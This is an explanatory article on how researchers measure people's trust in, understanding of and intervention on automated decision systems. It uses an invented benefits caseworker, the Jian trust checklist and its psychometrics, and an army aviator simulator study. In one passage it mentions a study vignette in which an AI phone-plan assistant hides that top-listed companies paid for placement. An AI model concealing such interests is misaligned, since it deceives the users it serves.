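# Measuring trust, understanding and intervention when people oversee automated decision systems

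## What trust, understanding and intervention mean, and how a measure is judged

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Researchers began to study trust in automation in earnest in the 1980s, first with industrial controllers and autopilots and later with artificial intelligence (AI). They use questionnaires about trust, tests of understanding, and records of what people did with the system's output.

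Marta, an invented caseworker, oversees a program that screens applications for a public benefit. The program recommends approving or refusing each application, and Marta either signs off or overrules it. In a batch of 100 applications, it gets ten wrong. Marta rates her trust in the program at 6 out of 7. She correctly answers eight of ten questions about how it works. She catches two of its ten wrong recommendations.

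These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. The 6 is what Marta expects of the program, the 8 is what she knows about it, and the 2 is what she did when it failed. The ten questions may have covered which documents the program reads but not where it tends to fail. Or she may know its weak spots well but have only ninety seconds for each file.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If Marta could see at a glance whether a recommendation was right, she would have no uncertainty and would not need to trust the system. Trust also requires vulnerability, meaning that the person has something to lose. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*,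 draw on older work on trust between people to say that an attitude held without any risk is better called confidence. A volunteer who rates a system with nothing to lose in an online experiment may therefore be reporting something other than trust.

Other writers have defined trust as an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See separate these using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance, which means accepting or using a system's output, is the behaviour. In the main rival definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. This definition does not fit an overseer well, because her job is to monitor.

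People's attitude to a system can differ from their behaviour. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, reports the reverse in students who called AI "terrible at math" but still used it. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

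Over-reliance means accepting wrong output. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation failed. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators lost much of the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

### Trustworthiness and calibration

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) separates actual trustworthiness, a property of the system, from perceived trustworthiness, a person's estimate of it. People form that estimate from cues, and it goes wrong if the cues are irrelevant or missing, or if people overlook or misread them. For Marta, the cues might be a certificate on the login page, the fluency of the program's explanations and the handful of files she has checked herself, though only the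 checked files give her much evidence of how often the program errs.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Marta's 6 out of 7 is about 86 per cent, and the program is right 90 times in 100, but this doesn't show that her trust is calibrated, because a point on a rating scale doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. A researcher can check whether ratings rise and fall with performance, but can't tell from the scale whether 6 is the right rating for this program.

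Even if Marta's trust were perfectly calibrated, she would not know which ten files to reopen. If she correctly expected 90 per cent accuracy and accepted every decision, she would miss all ten errors. It would help if her trust varied with the task, a quality Lee and See call specificity. Suppose 80 of the applicants are employees and 20 are self-employed, and the program makes two errors in the first group and eight in the second. If Marta trusted the program on wages and doubted it on business income, she would know to spend her time on the self-employed applicants, although her overall rating might still be 6.

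An overseer can trust and distrust a system at the same time. Visser and colleagues argue for treating distrust as a separate dimension, with suspicion and vigilance at its high end, so that a person can score high on both. The idea suits oversight well, but they say that empirical tests are scarce and that much of the work on it restates common sense.

### Understanding and intervention

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system decides and where it fails. Marta's might be that the program adds up declared income, compares it with a threshold and makes mistakes when earnings are irregular. Researchers test mental models with factual questions or with a prediction test (called a simulation test in many papers), which asks a person to predict the system's output for given cases and scores how many predictions match. Asking people how well they understand the system instead measures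 how confident they are in their understanding.

Intervention means overriding, correcting or stopping the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also include flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system. They add that an overseer needs to understand when to act and have enough control to do so. If Marta's office required a supervisor's signature for every override, her two catches might reflect that requirement more than her own judgement.

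Intervention performance is how often a person intervenes when, and only when, the situation calls for it. An overseer who rejected all 100 recommendations would catch all ten errors but also overturn 90 correct decisions. The figure of two in ten should therefore be reported with the number of correct recommendations that Marta overruled. Agreement with the system can't replace either figure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who simply complies with an accurate system will do well on most cases without having told good advice from bad. Researchers have several formulas for separating simple compliance from the ability to judge advice.

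### What the law asks of overseers

These measurements also have a use outside the laboratory, under European law. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so a program like Marta's is high-risk. *Article 14* of the Act requires such a system to reach its users in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

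The article does not set a desired level of trust or prescribe a test or pass mark for understanding. Its duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the EU's product-safety laws. High-risk systems already on the market by then and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

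### From answers to a score

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the field's methods, describes trust as a latent variable because it is an attitude, which researchers must infer rather than observe directly. They most often infer it from a set of Likert items, which are statements that a person answers on an ordered scale, such as 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, recommend five answer points for scales that run from none of a quality to a lot of it, and seven for scales that run between two opposites. Adding more than seven points improves a scale little.

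Researchers usually score a trust questionnaire by averaging the answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a typical set of ten statements about an AI fact-checker, each answered from 1 to 5. Two are reversed, so that agreeing with them means less trust, including "The AI system is NOT truthful in providing information to me". The researcher subtracts the answers to these from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5, so that a high number always means more trust. Reversed items also reveal careless answering, since a person who strongly agrees both that the system is honest and that it is not truthful is probably no longer reading the statements.

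Averaging the ten statements can give people with very different attitudes the same score. Six statements concern the system's competence, honesty and good intentions, and the other four concern willingness to depend on it. Someone who scores 5 on each of the first six and 1 on each of the last four averages 3.4. So does someone who scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 on the first six and 5 on each of the last four. The first person thinks highly of the system but is unwilling to depend on it, while the second doubts it but is willing to depend on it. The study's heading for the whole set is "subjective reliance", although the statements come from scales of trust beliefs and intentions and none of them records what anyone did.

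### Internal consistency

Researchers usually report next how closely the items of a questionnaire agree. The standard measure is coefficient alpha, which Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. Textbooks class it as a measure of "reliability", but in this field reliability also means how often a machine works correctly, so "internal consistency" is a clearer term. *We Can Do Better*, a guide for beginners, explains alpha with a six-item questionnaire, which can be split into two halves of three items in ten ways. Each split gives an estimate of how well the halves agree, and alpha is the average of the ten estimates.

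A version called standardised alpha needs only the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of items, *r*. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together.) *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the formula:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If the items in a scale have an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.68 with five items, 0.81 with ten and 0.90 with twenty, even though the items agree equally well in each case. This is why Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, warn against taking a high alpha at face value. They report that authors accept values from 0.70 to 0.95, and that a value above 0.90 may mean that several items are the same question in different words.

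### Factor analysis

Alpha does not show whether a questionnaire measures one thing or several. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers vary together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying quantity, called a factor. Each item has a loading, which measures how strongly it is related to its factor.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reproduces the loadings of a questionnaire with 16 pairs of adjectives, which fall into three groups named expertise, integrity and benevolence. "Competent–incompetent" loads at 0.81 on expertise and "honest–dishonest" at 0.84 on integrity. "Helpful–hindering" loads at only 0.37 on expertise, so its connection to that group is weak at best. People choose the names for the groups, which come from the data. "Moral–immoral" has one of the highest loadings,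 0.91, on benevolence, though many readers would have expected it under integrity.

A pattern in one sample may be due to chance, so careful researchers look for factors in one set of answers and check them on another. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about generative AI use, describes a scale whose developers found four styles of reliance in 800 responses and then tested that structure on 730 others they had held back.

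### Consistent and still wrong

Suppose Marta's office wants to know how well its staff understand the program. It asks four caseworkers to rate three statements from 1 to 7 and gives them the ten-question test. The numbers are invented, and a real study would need far more than four people.

| Caseworker | "I know how the program decides" | "Its reasons are clear to me" | "I can follow its decisions" | Average | Test answers right, of 10 |
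|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 7 |

The three statements correlate at 0.93 on average, which gives an alpha of 0.98. The average rating has practically no correlation with the test result (−0.10). The questionnaire very consistently measures how sure people feel.

Validity, which is missing here, means that a score measures what its label claims. Boateng and colleagues describe several ways to check for it. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same thing. If the test is sound, the office's questionnaire lacks convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that the score does not track things it should differ from. If the ratings rose and fell with the caseworkers' general self-confidence, that would be a second sign that the questionnaire is not valid.

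Questionnaires can pass checks of this kind even when their items are meaningless. In 2017 the psychologist Andrew Maul took an established questionnaire on whether people think intelligence can change and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". Alpha was 0.91, and the scores correlated at 0.41 with those from the real questionnaire, which a researcher could have reported as convergent validity. Maul then tried items in dummy Latin and items containing only a number, and alpha was 0.96 both times.

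Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, investigated why. They gave the gavagai items to 610 people, and 81 per cent said they had read some meaning into the word, so most were answering a question whose meaning they had supplied themselves. When 548 people answered items with invented adjectives, the usual one-factor model fitted almost perfectly. Closer analysis found three separate groups of people, who stuck to the midpoint, disagreed with everything or answered more or less at random. Arias et al. criticise researchers who take a good fit as proof, not factor analysis itself. They argue that researchers should first say what process they expect to produce the answers and then test for it.

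Criterion validity means that the score is related to an outcome outside the questionnaire, measured either at about the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity), which makes it harder to get by accident. How useful this evidence is depends on the outcome chosen. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports that a three-item short form of the Jian checklist, a widely used trust questionnaire, predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But intention comes one step before behaviour in Lee and See's chain, and *Beyond AI Literacy* also cautions that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

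Measuring behaviour instead of intentions would not be enough either. If a study finds that people with high trust scores accept more of a system's recommendations, that is good evidence that the questionnaire predicts reliance. Marta fits this pattern. She gave the program a 6 and accepted eight of its ten wrong recommendations, and in such a study each of those eight mistakes would count as support for the questionnaire.

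## The most used trust questionnaire: the Jian checklist

The Jian checklist consists of twelve statements about an automated system, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) calls it by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has more than 1,400 citations. Researchers still disagree on how to score it. Some average all twelve answers into one trust score, while others compute separate scores for trust and distrust, and the choice can change a study's result.

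### From words to statements

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report for the US Air Force, describes the work behind the checklist. Earlier questionnaires were based on their designers' theories of trust. Jian and colleagues started from vocabulary instead, using a method from earlier research on sitting comfort. They also wanted to check two common assumptions: that distrust is simply the opposite of trust, and that people mean the same thing by trust in a machine as by trust in a person.

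The researchers began with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which yielded 38 more words. The researchers then removed 60 words as unrelated or ambiguous, including "assertion", which some students linked to trust and others to distrust. They reported that 96 words remained, although 138 plus 38 minus 60 is 116.

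Next, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Each person rated the words for only one of the two, thinking about either other people, automated systems or trust in general. Words with a high average rating for trust tended to have a low one for distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that a single scale could measure both.

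The data don't support such a broad conclusion, because the correlation is across words, not people. It shows that English speakers associate "loyalty" with trust and "sneaky" with distrust. Nobody in the experiment rated a machine, so the result can't show whether someone who trusts a machine can also distrust it. People would also sort "joy" and "sadness" onto opposite sides, but a parent at a child's wedding can feel both.

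In the last experiment, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", that can be made from the 30 words most strongly related to trust or distrust (15 for each). Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which groups similar items, to sort the words into twelve clusters, and wrote one statement for each cluster. The clusters varied in size, so "The system is reliable" represents six words (honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship and love), while "I am familiar with the system" represents only familiarity.

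Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, check each questionnaire against 13 points of good practice. The Jian checklist meets six of them. The reviewers found no definition of trust in the journal paper, no measure of internal consistency and no test of validity. They also noted that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The data do not show that people who rate a system as reliable are thinking of anything like friendship or love.

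The reviewers also suspect that the twelve statements come from the clusters for trust between people, not the clusters for trust in machines. The diagrams in the 1998 report support this, but their two captions may have been swapped, in which case the statements would come from the machine clusters after all. In the report's text, the machine clusters pair fidelity with loyalty and group suspicion with mistrust and distrust, which matches the diagram labelled as trust between people.

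Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed". They suggested validating the scale by letting a system get worse and recording whether people both used the system less and rated it lower.

### Two ways to score the same answers

The first five statements express distrust and the other seven express trust. Suppose Marta fills in the checklist for her benefits program. She has no reason to think the program dishonest, but she knows that a wrong refusal can leave a family without money.

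| Statement | Marta's answer | Answer for the single score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | 5 | 3 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 6 | 2 |
| 5. The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 6 | 2 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 6 | 6 |
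| 7. The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. The system has integrity | 5 | 5 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 6 | 6 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 6 | 6 |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 7 | 7 |

To get the single score, a researcher reverses the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8 and then averages all twelve. Marta's answers add up to 60, so her score is 5.0. To get separate scores, the researcher leaves the answers as they are and averages each group. Her distrust score is 20 / 5 = 4.0 and her trust score is 40 / 7 = 5.7. If *T* is the trust score and *D* the distrust score, then

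single score = (7 × *T* + 5 × (8 − *D*)) / 12

The single score might not distinguish Marta from a new colleague who has barely used the program. The colleague could answer 1 to all five distrust statements and average 3.6 on the trust statements, which also gives 5.0. Marta thinks well of the program and is wary of it, while her colleague has no complaint against it but not much confidence in it. An office deciding who should handle the difficult files would want to know the difference.

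Marta's 7 for familiarity raises her trust score from 5.5 to 5.7, but she would be just as familiar with a bad program after years of working with it. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found that the familiarity statement correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total of the others, while the other eleven all correlated at 0.46 or higher. Wright and colleagues suggest rewording the statement and testing the questionnaire without it.

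Whether a study reports an effect can also depend on the scoring rule. Wright and colleagues calculated both a single score and separate trust and distrust scores for 20 people who had used four versions of a program that helped them pick out possible threats. One version showed what it had learned from their input, and another required them to fill in the missing parts of its reasoning. On the single score, trust was significantly lower when people had to fill in the reasoning. On the separate scores, trust fell from 5.2 to 4.5, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and distrust did not change significantly.

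### Ratings of good and bad machines

A trust questionnaire should at least give higher scores to systems that work than to systems that fail. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States, who each watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the checklist after each. For each person, one system performed well and the other badly. The good car drove through a city without incident, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

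| Video | Trust score | Distrust score | Single score, by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.0 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 2.5 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 4.5 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 2.5 |

The difference between good and bad systems accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in trust scores and 41 per cent in distrust scores, both large effects. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern with written stories given to two groups of 270 people. The average single score was 4.66 for a medical app that had performed well in the past and 2.66 for one that had performed badly. Scores also fell when a system was unfair. In one story, an assistant for choosing a phone plan didn't tell the customer that the companies at the top of its list had paid to be there.

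These results show that the checklist registers obvious differences, but overseers rarely judge a system whose answers are as plainly wrong as "the sky is brown". Marta's program is right nine times in ten, and neither study shows that people would rate it higher than one that is right eight times in ten.

The viewers also had nothing to lose, so their ratings may not reflect trust in Lee and See's sense. Scharowski and colleagues asked them to rate how risky each scene was from 0 to 100. The scene with the good chatbot averaged 8 and the one with the bad car averaged 89, but the danger in the car scene was to a pedestrian in a staged video.

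### Ratings that lean upwards

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, tested whether the checklist itself influences the answers and found that the original version skews towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint of 4 may therefore not be evidence that people trust a system. They also found at least 100 reports that used the original version unaltered, so the skew may have affected a good deal of published research.

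The video study suggests one possible source. Reversing the distrust scores in the table gives 5.69 for the good chatbot and 3.19 for the bad one, about a point higher than the matching trust scores. The gap is about the same for both cars. People seem more willing to reject an accusation ("The system is deceptive") than to agree with praise ("The system has integrity"). The single score counts each rejected accusation as trust, so it is almost half a point higher than the trust score in all four groups.

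A constant lift of this kind does little harm when researchers compare two groups who filled in the same form, but it matters when someone reads a score on its own. Part of Marta's 5.0 would come from her unwillingness to call software underhanded, so the score alone wouldn't prove to her office that she trusts the program more than she distrusts it.

### One attitude or two

Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis to compare two models of the checklist. In one, all twelve answers reflect a single factor running from distrust to trust, while in the other, the five distrust statements reflect one factor and the seven trust statements another. They judged each model by three standard measures of fit. RMSEA measures how badly a model reproduces the relations between the answers, with a penalty for complicated models. SRMR is the typical gap between the correlations a model implies and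 those in the data. CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which the statements are unrelated.

| Measure of fit | Limit the researchers set | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

Two factors describe the answers better than one, but they don't fully account for them. The one-factor model fails on all three measures. The two-factor model passes two, but its RMSEA of 0.103 is still far above the limit. McGrath and colleagues also found that two factors met the limit for CFI (0.96) but not for RMSEA (0.09). Wright and colleagues found two factors in 503 completed checklists from six army studies and reported that the model fitted well. However, the test of fit they cite is statistically significant, which in this test means that the model departs from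 the data.

Trust and distrust scores in the video study correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues take this as a sign that trust and distrust are distinct, because it is weaker than the −0.95 from 1998. But the 1998 figure compares average ratings of words, so the two figures measure different things. The −0.70 also combines people who watched good systems with people who watched bad ones, and much of it reflects the difference between the videos. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. In an office where everyone uses the same program, which is closer to that situation, a person's trust score would be a poor guide to their distrust score.

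#### The case for a separate attitude of distrust

We would expect a weak correlation if people can trust and distrust a system at the same time, as Visser and colleagues argue. Scharowski and colleagues borrow a scheme from research on trust between people, which crosses high and low trust with high and low distrust. Someone meeting a chatbot for the first time has little of either. Someone who has seen it write good poems may trust it without distrusting it, and then rely on it for scientific references that it gets wrong. Someone who has seen only the wrong references may distrust it and stop using it even for poems. Someone who has seen both the good poems and the wrong references uses it for poems and checks every reference. Scharowski and colleagues consider this last combination, high trust with high distrust, the best of the four, and it also fairly describes a good overseer.

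They support the distinction with a questionnaire about feelings. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but −0.17 with distrust. Negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair should be the same size with opposite signs.

#### The case for an effect of wording

All five distrust statements are unfavourable to the system and all seven trust statements are favourable. The two sets also appear in separate blocks on the form. The second factor could therefore come from how people respond to unfavourable or neighbouring statements rather than from a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the wording problem and note that it has produced false factors in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites. McGrath and colleagues can't rule it out either.

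One way this could happen is through yea-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A yea-sayer gives higher ratings for both trust and distrust, which weakens the negative correlation between them. *Who's a yea-sayer?* (2022) found, across a set of studies, that people who generally trust others are also more inclined to agree with questionnaire statements on many subjects, which makes yea-saying a particular problem in research on trust.

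Yea-saying could also explain the figures on feelings. It raises all of a person's ratings together, which pushes up every correlation between them. Suppose trust and distrust were exact opposites, and their true correlations with positive feelings were 0.29 and −0.29. An upward shift of 0.12 would produce the study's figures of 0.41 and −0.17.

The average ratings of the videos also suggest that trust and distrust are more like one attitude than two. From the good chatbot to the bad one, trust fell by 2.57 points and distrust rose by 2.50. From the good car to the bad one, trust fell by 2.04 and distrust rose by 2.05. Trust and distrust could still have different causes that these videos did not reveal.

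#### What would settle it

The existing checklist can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that favourable statements will correlate with each other, as will unfavourable ones. "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive" are both about honesty. Yet in Wright and colleagues' data, with the distrust answers reversed, integrity correlated at 0.37 with deceptiveness and at 0.80 with reliability. The stronger correlation could arise because trust is a separate attitude from distrust and integrity and reliability are both grounds for it, or because both statements are favourable.

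A better test would add statements such as "The system is not dependable" and "The system is not deceptive", and mix up the order. If distrust is a separate attitude, answers to "not dependable" should be most closely tied to answers to "dependable", because "not dependable" expresses a lack of trust. If wording is the cause, "not dependable" should group with "deceptive" and the other unfavourable statements. Researchers could also look for events that change one score but not the other, such as discovering that an accurate program has been concealing something.

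Behaviour would provide the most useful evidence for oversight. If people with the same trust score check more of the system's output when their distrust score is higher, then the distrust score adds information, whatever its origin. Scharowski and colleagues recommend studies of this kind. In a related study by Wright and colleagues with 20 participants, trust scores were related to how many errors people thought the program made in all four versions, while distrust scores were significantly related to it in only one. With so few people, a real relation can easily fail to reach significance.

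Researchers looking for people who report both high trust and high distrust also need to avoid excluding them from the data. Before their analysis, Wright and colleagues removed a checklist as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. This rule removes checklists from careless people who tick the same number down the page, but it would also remove one from a careful overseer who answered 5 to most items in both groups because she trusted the system on some tasks and distrusted it on others.

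Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers never to combine the twelve answers into one score. This advice is stronger than their evidence supports, because if yea-saying causes the second factor, reversing the distrust items and averaging all twelve partly cancels its effect. Reporting the two scores separately is still better, because readers can calculate the single score from them but can't recover them from the single score.

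### A short form with three statements

Twelve statements are too many to answer repeatedly during a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept only the three on confidence, reliability and trust (numbers 6, 10 and 11 in Marta's table), and replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant". They tested this short form on two new samples of 182 and 180 people, giving it to half of each sample and the full checklist to the other half. Everyone read a story about the assistant for choosing phone plans.

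The short form separated good from bad assistants at least as well as the full version. When the stories differed in performance, its average rose from 2.66 to 5.22, while the average for all twelve statements rose from 3.45 to 5.05. It also separated them well when the stories differed in fairness, although none of its statements is about honesty or fair dealing.

The three-statement form had an internal consistency of 0.97. By the formula for standardised alpha, this requires an average correlation of about 0.92 between the statements. Statements that correlate this strongly are nearly the same question asked three times, a possibility Tavakol and Dennick warn about. Two of the three therefore add little information, though this may be acceptable in a form designed to be quick.

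The short form also strongly predicted people's intention to rely on the assistant, but this was partly due to the study's design. McGrath and colleagues measured intention with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", which people rated on a similar seven-point scale in the same sitting. In the two earlier studies, "I can trust the system" had correlated with intention at between 0.81 and 0.92, so it is hard to treat the two as different things. A high correlation with intention was also one of the criteria for choosing the three statements.

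Participants in these studies had no assistant to use, so the studies did not observe reliance. McGrath and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour. Evidence from people using real or simulated automation is separate from the studies described here.

The short form contains no unfavourable statements, so it can't produce a distrust score or offset yea-saying, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Two people with the same opinion of a system could get different scores because one of them is more inclined to agree. This is a minor problem when tracking one person over an afternoon, because that person's tendency to agree stays much the same, but it matters more when comparing overseers.

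### Changing "system" to "AI"

The original statements refer to "the system", which researchers often replace with something more specific. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the statements in this way. They themselves changed "system" to "AI" throughout, and the short form refers to "the AI assistant". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the checklist, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo the validation.

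A single word can change what people are rating. Marta might take "the system" to include the office's rules and its appeals procedure, and "the AI" to mean only the program that makes the recommendation. She might also have opinions about AI from the news that she wouldn't apply to a system she uses every day. Scharowski and colleagues found that their altered version had good internal consistency and distinguished good systems from bad. But they gave everybody the altered version, so their results don't show whether the same people would have answered differently about "the system". A researcher would have to assign the two wordings at random to find out.

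### Single ratings

Many studies ask only one question, such as how much a person trusts the system from 1 to 7. Marta's first rating of 6 answered a question like this. A single question is much quicker to answer than the full checklist. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task. In each round, they tried to recognise an image, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and then marked their trust on a line. The full checklist would have required 480 answers from each person.

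Repeated ratings can reveal changes in trust that a questionnaire at the end would miss. The researchers found that people showed outcome bias when they adjusted their trust, which means they judged decisions by how things turned out. An overseer with this bias might lose little trust after an error that happened to do no harm, although such an error is as good a reason to doubt the system as a harmful one.

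Scharowski and colleagues advise against measuring something as complex as trust with a single question. A researcher can't calculate internal consistency from one answer, and if a person misreads the question, no other answers offset the mistake. One rating also can't separate trust from distrust. Marta's single rating of 6 didn't show the wariness that appears in her checklist answers. And when researchers write their own question for a single study, nobody can compare their results with those of other studies.

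### Rival questionnaires

McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30 questionnaires measuring aspects of trust in technology. Some of the newer ones fill gaps that reviewers found in the Jian checklist, though they measure somewhat different things.

Unlike the Jian checklist, Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire begins with a definition of trust. Its 19 statements cover the system's abilities, how understandable it is, its developers' intentions and people's experience of similar systems. It mixes favourable and unfavourable statements on the same subject, such as "The system works reliably" and "A system malfunction is likely". Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* score it at 62 per cent, against 46 for the Jian checklist. They object that the statements don't capture the definition, and that Körber added two of them after finishing the analysis.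 The definition also closely resembles Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's, which is a poor fit for overseers.

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, designed a 16-statement trust questionnaire for people without technical expertise, using medical AI that predicts cancer and other health problems as their example. Experts reviewed the draft statements, and members of the public explained in interviews how they understood them. Jian and colleagues reported neither step. But Larasati and colleagues measure trust through the things thought to influence it, including whether people feel they understand the system. If a hospital explained its system better, the trust score could rise just because staff felt better informed. The total score is therefore a poor way to study whether understanding leads to trust.

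Eric Chancey and co-workers adapted an older questionnaire in 2017 to fit Lee and See's theory. It covers what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) analysed earlier experiments to compare this questionnaire with the Jian checklist. Their paper, *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, reports that the two are only weakly related and suggests using them to capture different characteristics of trust. So a rise in trust on one questionnaire after a system change is little reason to expect a rise on the other.

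## Do trust ratings predict use of automation? A study of army aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared 17 army aviators' trust ratings on the Jian checklist with a log of what they did in a simulator. The aviators could switch the simulator's automation on and off, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real relation. Other research suggests that differences in trust between people are only weakly related to differences in use, but that one person's trust and use sometimes change together.

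### Four jobs and an automated helper

The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Before the experiment, they rated six statements from 1 to 5 to measure their general tendency to trust automated technology, which psychologists call a trait. Each then completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. After every trial, they used the Jian checklist to rate their trust in this particular system at that point.

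An automated helper could take over any of the jobs. The researchers set its accuracy at 70 per cent in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. They logged delegation (switching the helper on unprompted), compliance (switching it on after a prompt) and reliance (the amount of time it stayed on). The prompt appeared when performance on a job fell below a threshold.

Aviators who scored one point higher on the general trust questionnaire scored, on average, 1.38 points higher on the trust checklist after the trials (p = 0.047). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no real relation existed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Neither trust score significantly predicted the aviators' behaviour, with p-values well above 0.05.

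| Behaviour | p-value for general trust | p-value for trust after a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.738 | 0.990 |
| Compliance | 0.716 | 0.386 |
| Reliance | above 0.48 | above 0.48 |

The report's summary puts every p-value for use above 0.48, which overlooks the 0.386 for compliance, but neither figure is close to significant.

How often the aviators delegated depended heavily on the type of job. With 17 aviators and four trials, each job offered 68 chances to delegate. The aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Compliance was related to workload, which the aviators rated during the trials. Their ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one.

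The checklist was unlikely to explain the differences between jobs, because each aviator gave only one rating per trial for the whole system. A single rating can't explain why someone let the automation manage the resources but kept working the radio themselves. Separate ratings for each job might have explained more, because they would have captured what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system.

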